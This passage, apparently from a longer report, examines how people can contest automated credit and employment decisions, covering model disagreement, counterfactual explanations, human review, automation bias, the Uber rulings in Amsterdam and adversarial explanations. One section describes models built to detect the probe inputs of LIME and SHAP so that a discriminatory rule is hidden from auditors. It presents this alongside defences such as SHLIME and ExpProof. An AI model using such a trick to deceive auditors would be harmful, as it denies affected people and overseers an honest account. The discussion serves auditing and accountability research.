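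Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. The decision about her then depends on which model the lender uses. When engineers train a model, they choose its type for good reasons, follow convention on some technical settings, and arbitrarily pick the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random draws. Other choices would have produced other models, many of them accurate enough for the lender to use.

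Computer scientists call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many researchers define the set by similar accuracy alone. Freiesleben and colleagues also require that all the models come from the same selection process, so that each reflects the engineers' knowledge of lending equally well. The lender then has no evidence-based reason to prefer one model's answer to another's.

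Suppose the lender trains 100 such models and runs the nurse's application through all of them, and 35 approve while 65 refuse. Her data warrant either an approval or a refusal, though nobody knows which. If approval is correct, 65 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. At least 35% of the models therefore err on her case:

P(a randomly drawn model errs on her case) ≥ min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

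The bound of 0.35 concerns models drawn at random, and the lender has already drawn one, so it does not mean there is a 35% chance that the lender wrongly refused her. If 1,000 refused applicants had the same split of 35 to 65 and the majority of the models were right about 900 of them, 100 of the refusals, or 10%, would be mistakes. If the majority were right about only 500, half of the refusals would be mistakes. The bound holds in both situations.

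The estimate of the bound also tends to be too low if the lender trains few models. Suppose that, over all possible choices, half of the models would approve the nurse, so the true bound is 0.5. If the lender trains only two models, they will agree half of the time, and the lender will then estimate a bound of 0. Its average estimate will be 0.25.

Agreement among the models does not prove that the decision is correct, because 100 models trained on the same unrepresentative records can share the same fault. The calculation also assumes that the nurse's data are accurate, but all 100 models received the false telephone bill.

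Models disagree about an applicant for one of two reasons. Their estimates may all lie close to the threshold, say between 87% and 92%, in which case she is borderline. Or the estimates may range from 60% to 98%, which means that the training data hardly determine what to expect of someone like her. This lack of evidence seems the better reason for a human to review the case.

Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement between models as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, unless the lender has good reason to think its own model is superior. A split of 35 approvals to 65 refusals seems too weak to justify reversal, because the lender would still refuse the nurse if it decided by a vote among all 100 models. With 65 approvals, the case for reversal would be much stronger, because the lender's own procedure would usually have given her the loan.

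Freiesleben and colleagues propose telling applicants when equally good models give different results. Under their proposal, the lender should draw the models at random and build the set without regard to the applicant's data, which would also make it harder to select models that produce the same refusal. Each model would have to meet the same fairness standards as the one in use. The researchers do not measure how often equally good models give different results for real applicants, so it is unclear how many people this evidence would help.

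### Wrong data and facts the model never saw

The nurse has a more direct argument when the data about her are false. She has to prove what the correct data are, and the lender has to find out whether they change the result. To test this, Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which lets an applicant submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's estimate for each. When the nurse removes the telephone bill, the estimate rises from 88% to 93%, which is above the threshold. Together with the telephone company's letter, this shows that the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard.

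The argument depends on the model being right about people with her true data. A lender can hardly dispute this without rejecting the model it uses for everybody. However, correcting many data errors would not change the decision. If the lender had also recorded her income as €31,500 instead of €32,000, correcting this alone would raise her estimate only to about 88.3%, and she would still be refused.

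Using disagreement between models as evidence of a mistake assumes that the data are correct and the model may be wrong, while using false data as evidence assumes the reverse. In a real dispute, both the data and the model may be wrong. The lender could correct the file and then run all 100 models again. If 92 of them now approved the nurse, the lender would have few grounds left for the refusal.

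Some facts are missing from the data. The nurse has just signed a permanent contract, but the lender's model has no input for contract type. Perhaps 88% of people with her recorded data repay, but 95% of those who also have a permanent contract do. The refusal would then be correct given the data the lender used, but incorrect once the lender considers her contract. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

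They also offer a proof that, with perfect estimates, additional information never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, but the proof works only at a threshold of 50%. For example, a lender with a 90% threshold has 200 applicants with identical recorded data, of whom 184, or 92%, will repay. It approves them all and makes 16 mistakes. If it then learns that 100 of them have permanent contracts, and that 99 of those will repay but only 85 of the other 100 will, it approves the first group and refuses the second. It now makes one bad loan and refuses 85 people who would have repaid, for a total of 86 mistakes.

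A 90% threshold makes sense if one bad loan costs the lender as much as nine missed good ones. By that measure, its losses nevertheless fall from 144 to 94. So additional information improves decisions by the lender's standards, but it can increase the number of people wrongly refused. This is less of a problem when an applicant challenges a refusal, because she will mostly bring up facts in her own favour.

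Deciding how much such a fact should count is harder. The lender has no model that includes contract type, so the nurse has to argue that her contract raises her chance of repaying enough to change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a student accused of cheating, who shows her professor early drafts and handwritten notes. The professor can take them into account at once, but a program with fixed inputs cannot. The researchers expect a negotiation in which the lender should be most willing to listen if its model is inaccurate or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain.

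Some decisions are normatively incorrect even though nobody could have shown it at the time. For example, a lender may refuse an applicant because all the evidence suggests he will not repay, but he then wins the lottery and would have repaid.

### What counterfactuals catch and miss

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging a decision as discriminatory, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. An applicant who learns that her race changed the decision can object to that without proving that she deserved the interview.

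Huang and Grote show how much a counterfactual explanation can still leave out. They use the case of Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To support a discrimination claim, Behm needs the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he must also show that his disorder caused the low score and has little bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help him show this, but another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

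Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that is true of their decision, however large the change it describes. Suppose an applicant would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. He may base his complaint on race even if a program ranks the extra year of experience as the smaller change.

Checking for discrimination thoroughly takes many counterfactuals, because the problem may appear only when several characteristics are changed together. For example, a model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so ten characteristics with two values each give 1,023 counterfactuals to check.

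A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the model would not have predicted a high risk if he ate meat. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue is reasonable for most people, because such diets tend to contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. His diagnosis is overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense, and without the counterfactual he might not have known that it mattered. He also needs a lot of medical knowledge to make the connection.

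Counterfactuals are a poor way to find data errors. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She can discover the error if the bank happens to tell her that she would have succeeded with a ratio below a certain figure, because her actual ratio is already lower. A counterfactual about some other input would not reveal the error. Asking her to confirm the record would be easier and more reliable.

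### Letting applicants test the model

Huang and Grote propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model. This resembles what-if access, but applicants could also use it to look for discrimination and for patterns that do not fit them. It would also prevent decision-makers from sending only the counterfactuals that suit them. The nurse might use four queries as follows.

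| Change to her data | Result | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid telephone bill | 93%, approved | Demand reversal, with the telephone company's letter as proof |
| No career break | 88.3%, refused | Probably drop the suspicion that the break counted against her as a stand-in for sex |
| A loan of €8,200 | 90.5%, approved | Ask for a review of the model near her case |
| An income of €36,000 | 90.4%, approved | Plan a later application |

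She could easily have wasted all four queries. Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries over different kinds of data. They would extend model cards, which are short public documents about a model's performance, to include the inputs that matter most on average. They would also provide case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. A case worker could have suggested that Behm ask about the personality test, which he might not have connected with his illness.

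Explaining a model can help people adjust their data to get a better result. Those who are already well off may be best placed to do this, which could increase inequality. Some inputs are easier to manipulate than others. An applicant can change the amount requested without becoming a safer borrower, but faking an income is harder if the lender checks it against payslips. If asking for another €200 secures a loan, the lender also has a defect to fix, whether or not anyone exploits it.

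Queries can also reveal a model or the personal data behind it. A linear model with 20 inputs contains 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries that return exact estimates are enough to reconstruct it. A limit of four queries per person would not prevent this if six applicants pooled their results. The lender could return only "approved" or "refused", which reveals less, but then the nurse would not see how far an error had moved her estimate. Huang and Grote accept that protecting privacy requires a limit and that a limit makes people more likely to miss what they need. They would set the limit according to what is at stake.

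Trade secrets are an obstacle mainly when the applicant herself has to see the results. A regulator or a court could run the same queries for her under the CJEU's balancing procedure. Huang and Grote also mention the complaint that such demands would make institutions disclose more than they have to about their other decisions.

They argue that these risks exist but do not measure them, and they leave open how much risk is acceptable. But the lender need not let everyone run every query. Checking the nurse's record requires no access to the model, and rerunning her application with a proven correction requires one query, which was enough to settle her case. Reconstruction and gaming become serious risks only when people can query the model freely, and the lender could reserve that access for people who have some reason to suspect discrimination or a faulty model.

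### Explanation research and legal needs

Lawyers and computer scientists have raised similar doubts about the wider field of explainable AI. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared the field's methods with the requirements of several areas of European law and concluded that they did not fully meet them, especially for correctness and confidence estimates. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research in the field focuses on technical metrics instead of legal compliance.

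Sovrano and colleagues tried to close the gap by translating duties in the EU's AI Act into properties of explanations. For the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions, they required that an explanation be faithful, stable and short. They scored each explanation method on these properties and averaged the scores. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors at 0.68.

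A high score does not mean that a method helps anyone find a mistake, because that is not one of the properties being scored. Freiesleben and colleagues judged that a counterfactual variant of SHAP could not reliably detect even an inaccurate estimate somewhere near the person's case, because it relies on data points far from that case. A lender could therefore choose the method with the highest score and still leave the nurse without grounds for a challenge.

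*An uninterpretable right* attributes the problem to a mismatch between legal and statistical reasoning. Legal explanations presuppose causes and justifications, and counterfactuals cannot turn a statistical inference into a legitimate reason. Górski (2026) makes a similar case about credit scoring in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because lenders formally comply while applicants learn nothing they can use. In studies he took part in, lawyers were unsure what to make of such explanations. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but received texts in which a program had highlighted the passages that influenced it most.

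Górski proposes giving applicants a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connects them in an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can follow. He compares the lender with a judge, who isn't expected to explain which neurons fired during deliberation. A justification would help the nurse if the lender told her that it refuses people with recent unpaid bills and that her file contained one, because she could then dispute both the rule and the fact.

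A lender's justification may differ from what actually produced the estimate, just as a judge's published reasons may differ from what actually persuaded the judge. The nurse could then refute every reason in the letter without addressing why she was refused. She needs the justification to know what the lender is prepared to defend, and information about the model and her data to check whether those reasons led to the refusal.

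Someone also has to write the justification and take responsibility for it. Górski points out that a Polish court may follow an expert's opinion but cannot justify its judgment merely by reporting what the expert decided. He expects the same of a bank that buys a credit score.

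## What human review needs in order to change decisions

How well a bank employee can review a refused loan depends on what information the bank gives her and what it lets her change. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, take the main conditions for human intervention from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, the intervention must be "meaningful". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If the affected person requested the review, the reviewer must also consider whatever that person adds.

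### What reaches the reviewer

The employee who reviews the nurse's refusal could have very little material to work from or a great deal. Each row of this table adds one thing to the row above it.

| What the employee has | What she can do |
|---|---|
| The score (a 12% risk) and the threshold (10%) | Confirm that 12 is more than 10 |
| The nurse's file | Read the unpaid telephone bill among dozens of other entries, with no sign that it is false or that it mattered |
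| An explanation of the refusal | See that the bill decided the case, and ask whether so small a debt should |
| The nurse's objection and the telephone company's letter | Conclude that the bill belongs to somebody else and that the refusal was a mistake |
| The authority to grant the loan | Grant it |

An employee who sees only the score can agree with it or guess. The file helps little, because it holds the same data the model used, including the false entry. An explanation directs her to the bill, but every record she can see still lists the debt as owed, and only the nurse can tell her otherwise. If the employee believes the nurse but cannot grant the loan, the challenge does not change the decision.

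She could also ignore the model and judge the application afresh, without needing an explanation of it. This works for some decisions. If a taxi company's software flags a driver for taking a detour to inflate the fare, an employee can look at the route on a map and ask him why he took it. But nobody can tell by reading a file whether a borrower's risk is 12% or 8%. Maja Brkan, a legal scholar quoted by Lazcoz and de Hert, similarly argues that a human can review a decision in depth if it is a simple sum of facts about one person, but will struggle to justify a different result if the system relied on complex relations in data about many people. Reviewers therefore need explanations more for predictions than for accusations of misconduct.

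Most of the debate about explanation concerns what the affected person should receive. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* argues that explanations also have to pass between the people who set a system's goals, those who write its criteria, those who apply them to cases and those who review the results. Tools that nobody can understand interrupt all these exchanges. They also make it harder to assess whether the criteria suit an unusual case, which reviewers often have to decide.

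The employee may also have to gather facts, such as by calling the credit bureau. She should then correct the record as well as the result. If she grants the loan but leaves the bill in the nurse's file, the false debt will also affect the nurse's next credit card application. She should also give the nurse an answer. Lazcoz and de Hert report that France's Constitutional Council, in a 2018 decision, linked human intervention to the ability to explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how the system had processed their data.

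Lazcoz and de Hert read Article 22(3) of the GDPR as putting the right to contest first, with human intervention and the right to express a view there to make contestation work. On this reading, a reviewer who never reads the objection has missed the purpose of the review. They also discuss Reuben Binns's criticism that review on request depends on people having the time and resources to ask for it. Such review also corrects errors in one direction only, because the nurse will complain about a wrong refusal but nobody complains about a loan that the lender should not have granted.

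### What reviewers miss when nobody objects

Courts in the United States review millions of cases a year in which one side does not respond. When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no response, the court can grant a default judgment based only on the company's papers. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Although people decide these cases, the court's staff are in the same position as someone reviewing an automated decision that the affected person has not challenged, with only the file to go on.

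Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgments to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect them. Of these cases, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on any of the grounds the researchers checked, although six had a major defect.

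The staff had no defendants to point out errors, and they also had very little time. They spend about four minutes on a case, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file of some 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues later gave similar cases to law students, with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students working without AI rejected the case in 8 of the 11 instances where it had a major defect. This result counts against the claim that human intervention needs contestation, since a routine check found most of these defects without a defendant's help.

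All the defects found in the audit, however, were visible in the companies' own papers. A careful reader can notice that a claim was filed too late or lacks a signature, but cannot tell that the defendant paid the debt in cash, or that the debtor is another man of the same name, if the papers do not mention it. The nurse's telephone bill is an error of this second kind. A challenge is therefore most valuable for supplying facts that the file lacks, while catching errors inside the file mainly takes time and a good checklist.

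### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

Reviewers with everything they need may still accept the machine's answer too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The European Commission raised this concern in 1992, while drafting the Data Protection Directive. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the Commission warned that sophisticated software can look so objective that human decision-makers give its results too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility.

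People can err by accepting a machine's wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting its correct advice (under-reliance), so experimenters have to count both. Green and Chen documented this problem in 2019 in online experiments that asked laypeople to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Participants who saw a computer's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was.

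In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The AI was about as accurate as the participants on tasks such as judging whether a product review was favourable. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement, though many researchers had hoped they would help people notice bad advice.

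Later work has found the same effect with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave its sources. This is probably because readers can open a source and see whether it supports the answer, whereas a model's account of its own reasoning gives them nothing to check it against.

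Worledge and colleagues built this idea into a tool for the court in Los Angeles. The tool, called the Default Assistant, uses a language model to recommend whether a case satisfies each legal requirement. It briefly explains each recommendation and quotes the passages it relied on, which the user can open on the original page. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each student 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, averaged across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%). The table gives the share of correct judgments for four of the seven requirements.

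| What the student had to check | Student alone | Student with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Whether the sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The assistant helped most when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact, and hardly at all when they had to compare two figures in known places. Students caught most of its mistakes but accepted some where students working alone had judged correctly, so the citations did not eliminate over-reliance. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

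It is unclear how much of this gain came from the citations, because no group received the recommendations without them. Citations were also unusually well suited to this task because the papers contained the answer to every question, whereas a lender's file contains no passage that proves an applicant will repay. But a lender can still cite the data behind a score. An employee who sees only "Payment history: minus 5 points" has nothing to check. With a link to the telephone company's entry, including the account holder's name and address, she might see that the bill belongs to a previous tenant.

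*AI Knows Best?* (2025) examined decisions about tutoring and found that people working with an AI mostly scored below the 80% that the AI achieved alone. Explanations helped modestly, especially when they combined written reasoning with highlighted text, but participants took longer on the tasks when they had the AI's help. If AI help also slowed down reviewers in an overworked department, they might stop reading the explanations.

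The best evidence that professionals do not simply obey algorithms comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised controlled trial (N = 4,681) in which an algorithm gave real-time support to workers deciding which reports of possible harm to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and simulations suggest that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial deserves more weight than an online task because it took place in a real workplace with serious outcomes. However, the workers used the advice to make first decisions and did not have to overturn a decision their employer had already made.

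*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, finds that most studies recruit crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. These workers do not have to face the person they decide about, or a manager who dislikes reversals. Besides accuracy, the studies often measure how frequently participants agree with the AI, or switch to its answer after first disagreeing. A high rate of switching could mean blind deference or good judgement, depending on whether the AI was right.

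None of the experiments described here included an affected person who objected. They show how people treat a machine's advice when they have little reason to doubt it, but a reviewer of a contested decision already has a reason, and sometimes a letter that proves the machine wrong. Such a reviewer would probably defer less to the machine. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of employees the same mistaken refusals and showing only one group the applicants' objections.

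### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, used the evidence on deference to criticise the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a dubious tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

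Green wanted to replace this with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

Lazcoz and de Hert share much of the diagnosis. They describe officials under pressure who cannot question the risk rankings they receive, and they accept that human intervention "is not a panacea". But they would keep human oversight and have decision-makers plan, test and document it in a data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that the GDPR requires before certain kinds of data processing. Decision-makers would also keep evaluating the oversight while the system is in use. A lender would have to show that its reviewers can and do change decisions. The weakness is that the lender writes the assessment itself, whereas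 Green wants people outside the agency to have a say.

The newer experiments also weaken Green's first step, the general claim that people can't oversee a machine. Trained law students with a suitable tool reviewed cases more accurately than students without one, and an algorithm helped child protection workers direct investigations towards children at greater risk, although they did not follow it mechanically. So people can sometimes oversee a machine, but in both studies researchers designed the arrangement with the institution and then measured it, which is close to what Green asks agencies to do. The results don't justify an employer in appointing a reviewer and assuming that the review works.

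Green's evidence mostly concerns people who check a machine's output before it takes effect. A person who reviews a contested decision, by contrast, hears from somebody who knows the facts and has an interest in finding the mistake. This difference does not justify the rules Green criticises, many of which provide no way to challenge a decision, but it suggests adding one before abandoning human review.

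Human oversight is also more likely to legitimise a bad system if courts accept a human's presence as sufficient. If they ask what the human did, a company gains little by employing people to approve whatever its software recommends. This issue came before the courts in Amsterdam in a case involving Uber, the ride-hailing company.

### Four drivers and a fraud team in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments on drivers' claims against Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, each driver received a message saying that the decision was final, but only one message described what the driver had allegedly done.

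Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules to flag suspicious behaviour, and two members of its operational risk team were then responsible for the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud. On paper, then, they could investigate a case and depart from the software's result. The court of first instance accepted that the review was genuine, but the appeal court overturned this finding, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

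The appeal judges wanted to know how Uber's employees had influenced the decisions, but Uber did not explain. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that the team worked remotely from an office in Kraków, and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its members had. In three of the four cases, the court also saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the driver or let him give his side. It concluded that the human involvement had not been "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the three decisions as solely automated and found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

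The court decided differently about the driver who had received the more specific message. Uber had interviewed him before it deactivated his account, and because he had been able to answer, the judges found it plausible that a human had really intervened. The interview gave the interviewer information that the software lacked, so she could have had a reason to reach a different result, although this does not prove that she had an open mind.

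Because of this finding, the court rejected the driver's request for meaningful information about the logic, holding that the right to it covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) objects in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments, that an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. For the other drivers, the court required Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber's trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

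Uber then tried to meet the order by describing its human review. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the drivers, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that two drivers received more information about what the employees did but nothing useful about the automated part. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had not complied and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The appeal court had found that the employees contributed almost nothing, so describing what they did could not explain why the drivers had lost their work.

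Uber told reporters that it was disappointed and had robust processes, "including meaningful human review". It stressed that the rulings concerned only a few drivers, whose accounts it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### The fine of €824,990,000

A much larger case began with complaints by 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took to the French data protection authority in 2020. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for not informing drivers about them adequately. Sterling calls it the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR in the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Rijo (2026)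 calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The law allows up to 4%.

The dispute in the appeal court was about employees who did too little. The Dutch authority found that no employees were involved at all in the cases it examined. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". When Uber's software flagged possible fraud, it temporarily suspended the driver's account. Low customer ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were inactive. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

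Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and mentions 126 in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber also said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers can appeal if they believe Uber has made a mistake.

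The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. According to Rijo, the authority has not published a total either. Uber's assurance about human review is also weaker than it sounds, because the Amsterdam court found that human involvement in three permanent deactivations from the same period was little more than symbolic. The company has a better point about brief suspensions, since an hour without access to the app may not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A driver who loses a week's income, however, may not recover it even if a later appeal restores the account.

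Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published its summary in October 2026 (*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The courts may still reduce the fine or overturn the findings behind it. The Dutch authority states that Uber has ended the practices.

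Drivers have also challenged decisions that are made far more often than deactivations. On 2 September 2026 the campaign group Worker Info Exchange launched a class action in Amsterdam for drivers from the UK, the Netherlands and other countries, according to *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* by its funder, Digital Freedom Fund. According to the claim, published on the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak, Uber's software sets the driver's pay for each ride and decides which driver gets the ride, without human intervention. Uber could have an employee interview every driver it suspects of fraud, but it could hardly have one approve the price of every ride before the passenger gets into the car. If the drivers win, a human could still examine the pricing rules in advance and review individual fares when a driver objects.

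## Why explanations need to be tested by challenge and review

The lender that refused the nurse also writes the explanation she receives. Because she may use an accurate explanation to challenge the decision, the lender has a motive to give her a reason that sounds respectable and is hard to dispute. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation adversarial if the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. An engineer who explains her own model to debug it has no reason to deceive herself, but a lender can gain from a misleading explanation. It also loses little by giving one, because most applicants deal with it only once and never learn whether its reasons are accurate. Dun & Bradstreet's misleading score came to light because it contradicted the refusal.

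### Many explanations for one decision

A lender can mislead the nurse without writing anything false. Bordt and colleagues say it can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and, for some methods, the group of people the program compares her with. They applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 inputs, while a counterfactual method gave the largest weight to the ninth.

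The comparison group matters because SHAP measures how the applicant's data move her score away from the group's average. If a lender compares a woman only with other women, SHAP gives her sex a weight of zero, even if the model lowers women's scores. Changing the model can also change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two models of different types on a set of medical data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same.

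Engineers who don't want to mislead anyone face the same choice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a study of practitioners, 84% of the people interviewed said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an accompanying online study, practitioners either resolved the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something engineers can control when they train a model, so a regulator that required several methods to agree would not get independent confirmation.

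Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. This is convincing for weights, since "how much did income matter?" has several defensible answers, but less so for counterfactuals. "Without the unpaid bill, you would have received the loan" is either true or false of the lender's model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The lender can still choose which true counterfactual to give. In data on 1,000 German borrowers, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. If the lender tells the nurse about her income and omits the bill, a check will only confirm the statement about income, so she has to ask about the bill herself.

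### Models built to fool the explainer

The explanation programs LIME and SHAP test a model on invented applicants, many of whom resemble no real person, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how a dishonest company could exploit this by adding a detector that distinguishes invented applicants from real ones. The model then applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless rule to invented ones, so the explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes models of this type that decide only by a protected characteristic, while their explanations present irrelevant inputs as the most important.

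Researchers have since found ways to detect this trick. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the original experiment with data on criminal defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were much better at revealing the hidden bias. The 2026 study of Rashomon sets proposes a measure of explanation quality that always scored the correct explanation above the faked ones, whereas an older measure sometimes did not. These defences work against a known attack, but a company could look for another. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of this research, reports a 2022 proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair even when outsiders can see its predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model.

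Cryptography can rule out some forms of cheating while keeping the model secret. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. With each decision, the lender sends an explanation and a mathematical proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model using an agreed version of LIME. The lender and the applicant both contribute to the random numbers that LIME uses, so the lender cannot repeat the calculation until it likes the result. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking one took 0.12 seconds.

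ExpProof would stop a lender from deciding with one model and explaining another, but not the 2020 attack, in which a single model produces both the decisions and the misleading explanation while LIME runs as agreed. Somebody might notice the detector added to the model, since ExpProof assumes that the model's general structure is public.

### What applicants can check by pooling their letters

Applicants who cannot see the model could still compare their decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many applicants this would take in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. Suppose the lender tells the nurse that it refuses 97% of applicants who have an unpaid bill, earn less than €36,000 and ask for no more than €8,000. If one applicant in 500 fits this description, a pool of 10,000 applicants contains about 20 of them. If 8 of those 20 received loans, the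 97% figure is almost certainly false. But if only one applicant in a million fits the description, the nurse will probably be the only one in the pool who does.

The number of decisions needed to check an explanation grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people it covers, and this share can be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple example in which a linear explanation of a model with *d* inputs either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that groups of users cannot guarantee that explanations of such models are sound, and that an auditor needs access to the model. Their analysis does not cover the explanation method SHAP. Explanations that use short rules about a few columns of data are easier to audit.

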